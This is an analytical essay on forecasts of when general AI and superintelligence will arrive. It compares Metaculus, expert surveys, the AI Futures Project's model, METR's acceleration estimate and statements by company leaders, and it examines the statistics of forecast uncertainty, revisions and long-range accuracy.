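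Metaculus users have moved their date for the first general AI much earlier. The median on the question *When will the first general AI system be devised* was June 2033 in October 2025, April 2033 in late February 2026 and September 2032 in mid-March. By late October 2026 it was November 2030, 22 months earlier than in March. The two AI developments that most alarmed forecasters that autumn came in November, so a more recent median might well be earlier.

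Some of the October forecasts are hard to reconcile because together they put superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond the best humans, before the first general AI. Users expected superintelligence about 28 months after weakly general AI. Counting from September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the first general AI. The mismatch may arise because medians don't add up exactly and because only 357 people answered the question about superintelligence, compared with about 1,800 for weakly general AI and 1,900 for the first general AI. The robotics test could also explain the order, if users expect software to become superhuman before a robot can assemble the car.

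The lower quartile for weakly general AI, 23 September 2026, had already passed by the date of the copy, as had the LEGO question's lower quartile in 2025. Some answers may again be out of date, or some users may have thought an existing system already qualified. Language models have long been good enough at the SAT, so the date for weakly general AI probably depends mostly on the Atari game and on whether anyone runs the required Turing test.

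### Every task by 2047, but every job by 2116

The 2023 survey's forecast for full automation of labour was 69 years later than its forecast for HLMI. The two forecasts are inconsistent, because jobs are made up of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job. Full automation should therefore become feasible no later than HLMI. AI Impacts asked the two questions of separate, randomly chosen groups of the surveyed researchers, so the difference isn't due to one group having more optimists.

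Sarma and colleagues explain the gap by saying that full automation requires economic deployment as well as ability. But AI Impacts defines full automation as the point when, for any occupation, machines "could be built" to do the work better and more cheaply, which doesn't require deployment. Respondents may still have answered as if the question were about deployment, because "full automation of labor" sounds like a change in the economy.

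The order of the questions probably also matters. Respondents asked about full automation first estimated when particular jobs, including surgeon and AI researcher, would be automated, and named a job they expected to be among the last. Somebody who has just pictured a surgeon at work will find it harder to imagine machines doing everything. The HLMI group was asked about an abstract phrase without considering particular jobs first.

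Neither the median date for HLMI nor the one for full automation should be taken as what researchers believe, because a researcher who answered both questions and noticed the contradiction would have to change at least one answer, perhaps by decades. Sarma and colleagues note that the wording of a question can shift dates by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. However, both medians moved in the same direction between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, by 13 years for HLMI and 48 for full automation.

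### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

The AI Futures Project has built one of the most detailed models of how AI could progress from writing code to doing all intellectual work. Two milestones come before its version of AGI. An *Automated Coder* exists when the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. A *Superhuman AI Researcher* exists when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers without AI.

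The model has five steps:

1. **Measure ability.** The authors express AI's ability as "effective compute", the computing power used in training, adjusted upwards as training methods improve.
2. **Locate the Automated Coder.** They estimate how much effective compute it would need. At first they did this by choosing a METR time horizon that such a system ought to have.
3. **Project growth.** Effective compute grows with the supply of chips, the number of human researchers and the help that AI gives them.
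4. **Automate research taste.** Once AI writes all the code, people still choose which experiments to run, a skill the authors call research taste. An AI that takes over this as well is a Superhuman AI Researcher.
5. **Follow the feedback.** Better AI researchers build still better ones, until the model reaches Top-Expert-Dominating AI and then superintelligence.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's model for *AI 2027* did, partly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding.

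Step 2 was the weak point. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it isn't clear what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. In August they added two other ways to estimate when one will arrive. One extrapolates the leading AI company's revenue. The other, which they prefer, uses "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers.

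An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the authors assume that the part above 1 grows exponentially. If U is the present uplift, U* is the uplift at which a company would give up its programmers, and D is the doubling time of the part above 1, then the wait is:

D × log₂((U* − 1) / (U − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a threshold uplift of 20, and a doubling time of 5 months for the part of the uplift above 1. That part has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The table counts from mid-August 2026 and changes one estimate at a time.

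| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Wait | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Uplift is already 4 | 13 months | Sep 2027 |
| Uplift is only 1.04 | 44 months | Apr 2030 |
| Doubling takes 3.6 months | 15 months | Nov 2027 |
| Threshold is 32 | 25 months | Sep 2028 |

The date depends far more on present uplift than on the threshold, but present uplift is uncertain. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at about 4. A METR study measured an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thinks this was too low because people who found AI useful were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is a compromise between these figures, and he based his doubling time partly on other researchers' opinions.

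All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo found encouraging. The AI Futures Project concedes that the authors may have chosen estimates that confirmed what they already thought. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but Eli Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his numbers. Agreement between methods is weaker evidence if the same three people supplied the inputs for each.

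The forecasters then adjust the results by hand. For example, Brendan Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the probabilities to 60% and 80%.

### From 2030 to 2027 in three months

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median forecasts have changed substantially in a year. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the expected arrival of the Automated Coder more than a year earlier, partly because METR had published a new version of its time horizons.

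| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Lifland, by contrast, had moved his forecast later over the previous year. His median for Top-Expert-Dominating AI was 2031 in April 2025, 2033 in July and 2035 in November. Newspaper coverage of the later dates was confusing, so Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) published *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* to set out what they had said and when.

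The November revision came mainly from one report. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Rodriguez explains the evidence in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement). METR plotted the test scores of Anthropic's models, including three that the company hadn't released, and the line became about twice as steep around October 2025. More computing power didn't explain the change. New data or a burst of hiring might have started it but couldn't explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

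Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put AI's contribution to progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August they had judged that actual progress was at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. All of them now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and the probabilities they give for Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

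METR's finding is important evidence, but it is a weak basis for moving a date by three years. METR thought the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, and it could only measure tasks that are easy to score. Anthropic also removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% from the public version, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone would also fit a single jump with Mythos Preview and no lasting change of pace, since the acceleration is clear only when the unreleased models are included.

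There are also reasons to take the revision seriously. METR's own staff hadn't expected to find much acceleration. Kokotajlo had given about a 4% chance to benchmark trends speeding up as they did, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*. Mowshowitz thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is slightly less likely than not, but unless there is a slowdown, he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. His forecast seems to fit the evidence better than treating 2027 as the expected outcome.

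### What company leaders say

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that AGI might be two to three years away, down from his earlier estimate of three to five (Hunt, 2026, *Demis Hassabis cuts AGI timeline to two to three years*). The new estimate means AGI might arrive between late 2028 and late 2029. In late November, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the company, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50% to 65%, according to Inc. Russia.

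Legg's revision followed a run of scientific results, including a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, produced the proof with Claude and published it on 20 November. It has more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Within a week, Andrew Sutherland of MIT had run his own technical checks, and the proof passed all the main ones. Mathematicians have yet to understand it, and the Clay Institute hasn't recognised it. Another result from that fortnight was a new approach to quantum gravity, which a physicist developed with GPT-6 Astra. It remains much more doubtful because nobody can check it in the same way.

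Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, went further, arguing from the Riemann proof that AI should soon be able to automate AI research because that research is much less intellectually demanding than the Riemann hypothesis (BOL News, *Meta AI chief predicts superintelligence could reshape humanity by 2027*). However, checking time also matters, and research ideas take much longer to check than formal proofs.

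Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund, expects AGI around 2027 or 2028. Mint's *5 bold predictions on AI, gold prices, Anthropic, Nvidia and real estate* reports that he gave this forecast in a letter to his investors. His fund's returns depend partly on other people coming to agree with him.

All these people stand to gain from predicting early dates, but their recent forecasts have been more accurate than that suggests. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic, while superforecasters and the public were the furthest off. Events that leaders promised within six months tended to take six to 18 months. If Hassabis's two to three years also became one to three times as long, AGI would arrive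 between late 2028 and late 2035, but a pattern found in six-month promises may not hold for longer ones.

### What the sceptics say

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He complained that agents couldn't remember what he told them, used computers badly and lacked some basic mental abilities, and he thought these problems would take about ten years to fix. FutureSearch (2025) recounts that when his interviewer asked what was holding coding agents back, he answered "Actually making it work". FutureSearch had contributed to *AI 2027*, but predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long as the other forecasters thought. Coding agents have improved a great deal since Karpathy spoke, so his complaints about them carry less weight now, though one year of fast progress isn't enough to refute a ten-year forecast.

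Yann LeCun thinks language models are the wrong kind of system. In January 2025, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, predicted that within five years nobody would use them as the central part of an AI system. He said they lacked an understanding of the physical world, lasting memory, reasoning and the ability to plan. The year's mathematical results are evidence against his claim about reasoning. His claim about the physical world has held up better, since robots still often fail at housework. It matters most for definitions of AGI that require a robot, which LEAP's does not.

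Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of neural networks, argues that language models fail when a problem differs too much from their training data, and that they produce confident-sounding falsehoods. At the end of 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, that AI would not be able to do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, staking $2,000 against Brundage's $20,000. The tasks include writing a Pulitzer-quality book, writing 10,000 lines of code without a bug, and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. AI looks close to doing the last of these, but Marcus wins the bet if it can do seven or fewer of the ten.

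### Why the same results lead to dates twenty years apart

Different definitions account for only part of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Until November, for example, Kokotajlo and Lifland had medians two years apart, even though they shared a model and an office. In a post by the AI Futures Project, Lifland attributed their largest difference over the Automated Coder to intuition. Kokotajlo felt that progress in coding agents pointed to 2027 or 2028, while Lifland felt it would take longer.

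Much depends on whether a speed-up in research causes further speed-ups. Suppose that AGI is twenty years away at the pace of progress before October 2025, and that research now runs twice as fast. If the pace falls back to normal, AGI arrives in about 2046. If it stays doubled, the wait is ten years, and AGI arrives in 2036. But if the pace also doubles every year, the progress made after t years, measured in years at the old pace, is:

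2 × (2ᵗ − 1) / ln 2

This reaches twenty when t is about 3, at the end of 2029. Three people could therefore accept METR's estimate, agree on how much work remains, and still give dates up to 17 years apart. An analysis of what could stop the pace from rising further might have settled their disagreement, but it is among the parts that Anthropic removed from METR's report.

Forecasters also disagree about how well benchmarks measure the ability to do real work. Halstead cites preliminary results in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on tasks with verifiable answers. A forecaster who thinks this skill will carry over to open-ended research has a reason to expect a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, while one who gives more weight to the agent whose two conference papers the experts rejected will expect a longer wait. Sarma and colleagues add that leading benchmarks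 often stop being useful within two years, because models reach the top score or have seen the questions in training.

These two disagreements make the strictness of the definition matter more. If AI can improve itself quickly at everything, a strict definition delays the expected date by only months, because AI masters the last few occupations soon after the first. If it improves quickly only at tasks with clear answers, a system could write all of Anthropic's code in 2028 and still be worse than a good psychotherapist or diplomat in 2045. On that view, it makes sense to give an early date for an Automated Coder and a late one for LEAP's AGI.

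Sarma and colleagues see the move towards earlier dates as a stronger signal because surveys, prediction platforms and models all show it. But these methods are not fully independent, because Metaculus users and many of the researchers who answer surveys read METR's reports and the AI Futures Project's posts. An error in METR's estimate for Anthropic could therefore move several forecasts at once.

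The forecasts also differ in what they assume about politics. Metaculus and LEAP ask forecasters when AGI will arrive, allowing for any pauses or new laws. The AI Futures Project estimates when it would arrive if nobody deliberately slowed down. Suppose a member of the project gives Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 if nobody slows down, but also sees a 40% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent that. Her overall forecast is then 0.6 × 50%, or 30%.

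## How does stated confidence fall as the date moves further away?

Forecasters' uncertainty about a date grows roughly in proportion to how far away the date is. Metaculus users who expected Tesla's robots to go on sale in about three and a half years had a quartile range of six years. Those answering Metaculus' *When will a humanoid robot be created* (2023) expected a machine that passes for human in about 25 years, and their range was 36 years. To compare such forecasts, divide the quartile range by the lead time, which here is the wait from the day of the forecast to the median date:

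ratio = (upper quartile − lower quartile) / (median − date of forecast)

The table uses the most recent quartiles for each event.

| Event | Source and date | Years to lower quartile | Years to median | Years to upper quartile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla robots available to US consumers | Metaculus, Nov 2025 | 1.6 | 3.5 | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| First general AI | Metaculus, Oct 2026 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 10.0 | 2.1 |
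| Reliable, general household robot | Metaculus, Nov 2025 | 3.4 | 6.8 | 12.6 | 1.4 |
| General-purpose arm under $1,000 | Metaculus, Dec 2024 | 3.1 | 7.0 | 14.8 | 1.7 |
| Diaper-changing robot on sale | Metaculus, Dec 2024 | 8.4 | 15.5 | 36.0 | 1.8 |
| AGI, experts, if before 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute, Apr–May 2026 | 13 | 24 | 39 | 1.1 |
| Humanoid that passes for human | Metaculus, Dec 2024 | 12.0 | 25.1 | 48.5 | 1.5 |

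The robot ratios all lie between 1.4 and 1.8, although the lead times differ sevenfold. When the ratio is steady, the probability of any particular year falls as the date moves further away. Half the probability lies between the quartiles, so an average year in that range has a probability of about 8% for Tesla's robots and 1.4% for the humanoid.

The ratio of quartile range to lead time can rise even as forecasters become surer of the date. Between June and October 2026, the quartile range for the first general AI on Metaculus shrank from 12.2 years to 8.6. The lead time shrank by a larger proportion, from 6.7 years to 4.0, so the ratio rose from 1.8 to 2.1.

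The ratio is not much use for events that seem close. In October 2026, the median forecast for weakly general AI was ten months away and the range was about three years, part of which had already passed. That gives a ratio of 3.6.

### A constant chance every year

Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has the same chance of arriving each year, like the decay of a radioactive atom. If λ is the rate per year, the probability that it arrives within t years is:

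P(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

Setting P to 25%, 50% and 75% and solving for t gives the three dates:

- lower quartile: ln(4/3) / λ
- median: ln 2 / λ
- upper quartile: ln 4 / λ

The range between the quartiles is (ln 4 − ln(4/3)) / λ, which simplifies to ln 3 / λ. Dividing by the median cancels λ:

ratio = ln 3 / ln 2 ≈ 1.58

The ratio is therefore the same however far away the event is expected to be. If the median is ten years away, the quartiles are at about 4.2 and 20 years.

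Most of the robot forecasts are close to the constant-chance model. Tesla's quartiles were at 0.47 and 2.15 times the median wait, compared with 0.42 and 2 in the model. The experts' AGI forecast looks much more confident, partly because it assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which cuts off the late dates. A constant chance of about 2.2% a year gives AGI an 80% probability of arriving before 2100, matching the median expert's estimate. In the cases where it arrives by then, the quartiles would be 2036 and 2068, with the median in late 2049. The experts' range was only a little narrower, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065 and a median of 2050.

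The ratio can't show whether forecasters know anything about timing beyond an average rate. An engineer who has broken a project into steps might give a median estimate of 10 years, with quartiles at 5 and 20. Her ratio would be 1.5, almost the same as for a constant chance. But a constant chance with the same median gives about a 7% probability of completion in the coming year, while her forecast gives about 1% if her uncertainty follows a bell curve on a scale where halving and doubling are equal steps.

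Someone who assumes a constant yearly chance still has to know something to choose the rate, because a 2% chance and a 20% chance are very different claims about the world. A low ratio also doesn't mean that a forecast is good, since a company head who is sure of 2027 has a ratio close to zero and may be wrong.

A ratio well above 1.58 suggests that forecasters are unsure of the yearly chance itself. It could be high or low, depending on whether AI quickly improves its own research, and allowing for both possibilities spreads the dates further than any single yearly chance would. That could explain the ratio of 2.1 for the first general AI.

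### When small differences in a trend matter

Many AI forecasts rest on a growth rate, and a small disagreement about the rate becomes a large one after a few years. In May 2026 the longest task time horizon at 80% success was 3.1 hours, and plausible doubling times ranged from about four months to about seven. Reaching a horizon of h hours takes log₂(h / 3.1) doublings, and each one adds three months to the gap between the two forecasts:

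gap = (7 − 4) × log₂(h / 3.1) months

An eight-hour workday is only 1.4 doublings away, so the forecasts for it differ by four months. They differ by 17 months for a 167-hour workmonth and by 28 months for a 2,000-hour workyear.

The disagreement looks worse if we fix the date and ask what AI will be able to do.

| Date | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
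| May 2027 | 25 hours | 10 hours | 2.4-fold |
| May 2028 | 198 hours | 33 hours | 6-fold |
| May 2029 | 1,590 hours | 110 hours | 14-fold |
| May 2030 | 12,700 hours | 360 hours | 35-fold |

The two forecasters disagree about whether AI will reliably do one day's work or three in May 2027. For May 2030, one expects it to do more than six years' work and the other about two months'.

An error in the starting point changes the forecast dates much less. Starting from April's figure of 1.5 hours instead would delay the date for every task length by about four months at the faster rate and seven months at the slower one.

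Much of the spread in AGI forecasts must come from questions other than the doubling time, such as how long a task AI has to manage before it counts as AGI and whether the trend will last. If a forecaster's quartiles for the doubling time were four and seven months, with a median of about 5.3, her interquartile range for reaching any task length would be three months per doubling and her median lead time 5.3 months per doubling, a ratio of about 0.6. Published AGI forecasts have ratios of 1.1 and 2.1.

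To see how much the last question matters, suppose the trend has a fixed chance each year of stopping for good, perhaps because money or chips run out. The probabilities below use invented yearly chances of 10% and 20%.

| Yearly chance that the trend stops | Workmonth, 4-month doubling | Workmonth, 7-month doubling | Workyear, 4-month doubling | Workyear, 7-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
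| 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 82% | 70% | 72% | 56% |
| 20% | 65% | 47% | 50% | 30% |

A forecaster who believes in the seven-month doubling but sees a 20% chance of it stopping gives AI less than an even chance of ever reaching a workmonth, so she has no median date. If she put the chance of stopping at 10%, her median would be September 2029. Two people who agree on the doubling time could therefore report "2029" and "never" because they differ by ten points on the risk of a stall. Real trends can also resume after a pause, or speed up, as METR believes happened at Anthropic, which would spread the dates in both directions.

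### Doubt within forecasters and disagreement between them

A group's total uncertainty combines members' doubt about their own answers with disagreement between them. If the group's forecast is an average of everybody's probability curves, its variance splits exactly into these parts:

total variance = average of members' own variances + variance of members' mean forecasts

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that each forecaster's own doubt accounted for 49% of the total uncertainty, and disagreement between forecasters for 51%. These figures cover all the questions in the panel's first three waves that asked for quartiles, but not the AGI forecast, which came later. The split also depends on the curves the Forecasting Research Institute fitted to each expert's three answers, especially at the extremes, where the experts gave no estimates.

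The standard deviation of experts' forecasts for the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist rose from 5.7 percentage points for 2025 to 13 for 2027 and 22 for 2030. Experts' own doubt accounted for 65% of the variance for 2025 but 53% for 2030, because disagreement between experts grew faster. The standard deviation due to disagreement rose from about 3 points to 15, while that due to doubt rose from about 5 to 16.

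These ranges widen partly because the quantities being forecast are growing. Forecasts for two other questions in the same paper show a different pattern once that growth is taken into account. One is about the share of sales of recently approved US drugs that comes from AI-discovered drugs.

| Question | Year | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Upper ÷ lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless share of ride-hailing trips | 2027 | 2.7% | 7.1% | 20.1% | 7.4 |
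| Driverless share of ride-hailing trips | 2030 | 6.9% | 19.2% | 46.2% | 6.7 |
| AI-discovered share of drug sales | 2027 | 1.1% | 2.5% | 6.8% | 6.2 |
| AI-discovered share of drug sales | 2030 | 2.4% | 6.0% | 15.7% | 6.5 |
| AI-discovered share of drug sales | 2040 | 8.4% | 22.8% | 53.8% | 6.4 |

The drug range for 2040 is eight times as wide in percentage points as the one for 2027. But the upper quartile is about six times the lower in all three years, so the experts were proportionally no less sure about a date 15 years away than about one two years away. This is odd, because small errors in a growth rate build up quickly. A share can't exceed 100%, which limits the upper end for 2040, but the experts were still either too confident about 2040 or more doubtful than necessary about 2027.

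Headline medians don't show how much experts disagree, because LEAP usually reports the middle expert's answer to each question, including the questions about quartiles. Suppose three forecasters each assume a constant yearly chance, and their median waits are 2, 8 and 32 years. The middle answers are the second forecaster's, with quartiles at 3.3 and 16 years, so the gap between the quartiles is 1.6 times the median. These answers would be the same if all three forecasters agreed with her. Averaging the three curves instead puts the quartiles at 2.2 and 22.8 years and the median at 6.9, so the gap is 3.0 times the median.

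If LEAP formed its AGI quartiles in the usual way, its ratio of 1.1 also omits disagreement. If disagreement makes up half the variance there too, the full spread would be about √2 times as wide and the ratio would be about 1.5.

The 2023 survey of AI researchers shows how much this choice matters with real answers. AI Impacts averaged the researchers' curves. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the data using the median researcher's probability in each year. It also merged the question about all tasks with the one about all jobs, so the rows don't isolate the effect of the method.

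| Method | 20% by | 50% by | 80% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, all tasks | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Average, all jobs | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Median, both questions together | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

If the yearly chance is constant, the time between 20% and 80% probability is exactly twice the median wait, because ln 4 / ln 2 = 2. That ratio is about 3.3 for tasks and 9 for jobs on the averaged curves, but 1.1 on the median curve. Someone who saw only the median curve would think researchers were fairly sure about the second half of this century. Adamczewski found that median curves were always more concentrated than averaged ones. He chose the median for convenience and has very little confidence that it is the better method. He is much surer that charts should also show how far researchers disagree. A quarter of researchers gave full automation by 2048 a probability below 1%, and another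 quarter gave it more than 60%.

Researchers' estimates of the chance that all jobs will be automated by 2080 or 2100 cluster near zero and near certainty, so a group average of around 50% would describe hardly anyone's view. The researchers may not realise how divided they are. When *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* asked 671 of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of HLMI, only 10% said "a lot".

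Averaging everybody's curves can also mislead, because a mixture of well-calibrated forecasts is itself miscalibrated, according to statistical work cited in the LEAP paper. If each expert's range is already about right, adding the disagreement between experts makes the group look less certain than it should. But nobody has shown that experts are well calibrated about AGI, so leaving that disagreement out seems the worse mistake.

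### Ask for a year or ask for a probability

Some of the disagreement comes from the questionnaire. AI Impacts asked a random half of its 2023 respondents to name years and the other half to give probabilities, the same split as in 2016. For HLMI, the second group gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 40 years ahead.

Counting from 2023, respondents who named years put the even-odds date for HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, while those who named probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two forecasts with equal weight, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* says it isn't known which is more accurate.

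The effect extends beyond HLMI. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI could do a shop assistant's job by 2043. In the group that named years, only about 15% put the 50% date that late. Surveys in 2016 and 2022 also found a shift in the same direction.

The format changes people's apparent confidence as well as their dates. Adamczewski lists the middle answers for HLMI before any curve-fitting:

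- People who named probabilities gave 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. A constant yearly chance that reaches 50% in 40 years would give 16%, 29% and 50%.
- People who named years put 10% at 5 years, 50% at 20 and 90% at 50. A constant chance with the same median would put 10% at 3 years and 90% at 66, so these answers are more concentrated.

The reason is unclear. One guess is that people spread their answers over whatever scale they are shown. Someone asked for the probability 10, 20 and 40 years ahead may treat 40 years as the far end of the reasonable range and hesitate to give it 90%, while someone asked when the probability will reach 90% has to name a date.

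The 17-year effect of wording is larger than the 13 years by which the HLMI date moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. That movement was probably still real, since both surveys mixed the two formats. Even the format that gave the later date in 2023 produced a figure of 34 years, shorter than the combined 37 years in 2022. Comparing surveys that used different formats can mislead. LEAP asked its panel for the years of AGI, the format that gave earlier dates in the AI Impacts surveys, so its 2050 date might have been later if it had asked for probabilities instead.

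### Should anyone be able to predict a revision?

If a forecaster expects to raise her probability next month, she already has a reason to raise it today. Suppose she gives AGI by 2030 a 40% chance and is waiting for a test result that is equally likely to raise her forecast to 60% or lower it to 20%. The average of those is 40%, so although she expects a large change, she has no reason to move her forecast in either direction yet. Repeated revisions in one direction are therefore a sign that forecasters are reacting too slowly to what they already know.

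This rule needs one adjustment when the event hasn't happened yet. On Manifold, a general household robot before 2030 had a probability of 67% in January 2025. With a constant chance over the remaining five years, the robot had about an 18% chance of arriving by December. If it didn't, less time would remain and the probability should fall to about 60%:

0.18 × 100% + 0.82 × 60% ≈ 67%

The average probability is unchanged, but it drifts down among events that haven't happened. Manifold's probability was 49% that December, so passing time explains about 7 of the 18 points it lost. For the same reason, if the chance of arrival stays constant over time, the median date moves one month later for every month without an arrival.

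| Event on Metaculus | Period | Months elapsed | Change in median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diaper-changing robot on sale | Dec 2024 to Nov 2025 | 11 | 13 months later |
| General-purpose arm under $1,000 | Dec 2024 to Nov 2025 | 11 | 7 months later |
| Machine matches a kindergartner at LEGO | Dec 2024 to Nov 2025 | 11 | 6 months later |
| Robot that builds a personal computer | Jun to Oct 2026 | 4 | 6 months earlier |
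| Weakly general AI | Jun to Oct 2026 | 4 | 10 months earlier |
| First general AI | Oct 2025 to Jun 2026 | 8 | 4 months earlier |
| First general AI | Jun to Oct 2026 | 4 | 27 months earlier |

The starting date for the LEGO forecast comes from Metaculus' *When will there be machine-kindergartner parity in LEGO construction?*. The starting date for the computer-building robot comes from Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*, and its October date comes from *Questions by exmateriae*, a list of questions by the Metaculus user exmateriae.

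Over eleven months in 2025, forecasters moved their robot dates later by about nine months on average. The passage of time could explain a change of that size without any bad news or loss of confidence. In 2026 the computer-building date moved earlier. In Metaculus' *Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*, the probability of a robot under $20,000 rose to 74%, from 45% the previous November, when time alone would have lowered it to about 39%. Extending the 2025 revisions would therefore have given the wrong forecast for 2026, as should happen if forecasts are coherent. The evidence is thin because only a few dozen people answered most of these questions and the same news affects all the forecasts.

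The AGI surveys are more troubling because the median date for HLMI moved earlier each time, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024. The passage of time should have pushed it later. Three moves in the same direction would happen by chance a quarter of the time if either direction were equally likely, and different researchers answered each survey. But the size of the last two moves suggests that researchers had been too slow to take language models seriously.

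Metaculus users have moved their AGI dates both earlier and later. By about 2023 they expected weakly general AI in January 2026, some 25 years earlier than they had expected in early 2020, according to The Decoder. By June 2026 the median had slipped to June 2028. That is a delay of about 29 months over roughly three years, again close to what the passage of time alone would produce.

A better test is to ask the same people the same question twice. LEAP did this with its question about AI's effect on society by 2040, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times, nine months apart. The average answer on Silver's ten-level scale rose by 0.20 among experts and 0.39 among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute found that 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.

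The 2023 survey also suggests that forecasts of distant dates are less stable than forecasts of near ones. AI Impacts asked about 32 specific tasks in both 2022 and 2023, and researchers expected most of them within ten years. Their forecasts moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11, with an average shift of one year earlier. Over the same twelve months, the expected date for a machine that can do every task moved 13 years earlier, which shortened the original wait by about a third.

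## How accurate have forecasts made five, ten or twenty-five years ahead been?

Hardly anyone has properly scored forecasts made ten or more years ahead. The best set, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997, is about nuclear weapons and national borders. The forecasters did better than many sceptics thought possible. As late as 2015, Tetlock wrote that there was no evidence anyone could predict more than the obvious about politics or economies ten years ahead.

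### Bombs and borders

*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts made by 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, the last of which came due in 2022. Both groups estimated how likely each of about twenty countries was to declare itself a nuclear power and test a bomb within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged how likely 40 possible border changes were, from a breakaway in Sudan to a new frontier between Russia and Ukraine. Fifteen people counted as nuclear experts and nine as border experts, based on what they said about their careers and, in 1997, their writing.

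The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better. The last column shows the score of a hypothetical forecaster who knew how often such changes would happen but not where. This is a hard standard to beat, because nobody could have known that frequency at the time.

| Subject | Years ahead | How often it happened | Experts | Other forecasters | Knowing only the frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
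| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Borders | 5 | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Borders | 10 | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Borders | 25 | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The scores get worse as the dates get further away, but so do the imaginary forecaster's scores in the last column, because changes that are rare over five years are less rare over 25. Dividing each forecaster's score by the one in the last column allows for this. On borders, the forecasters' error was about two-thirds of the imaginary forecaster's at both five and ten years, but almost nine-tenths at 25, so they lost most of their advantage between ten and 25 years. The nuclear experts' error was a third of the imaginary forecaster's at ten years and half at 25. These ratios are rough because the published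 scores have only two decimal places. The five-year nuclear scores are even less informative because they depend on a single event, Pakistan's tests in 1998.

Expertise improved forecasts made 25 years ahead about nuclear weapons, but not about borders. Nuclear experts gave an average probability of 72% to the changes that happened and 9% to those that didn't, while other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. Border experts gave 37% and 14%, slightly worse than the 41% and 14% from people with no special knowledge.

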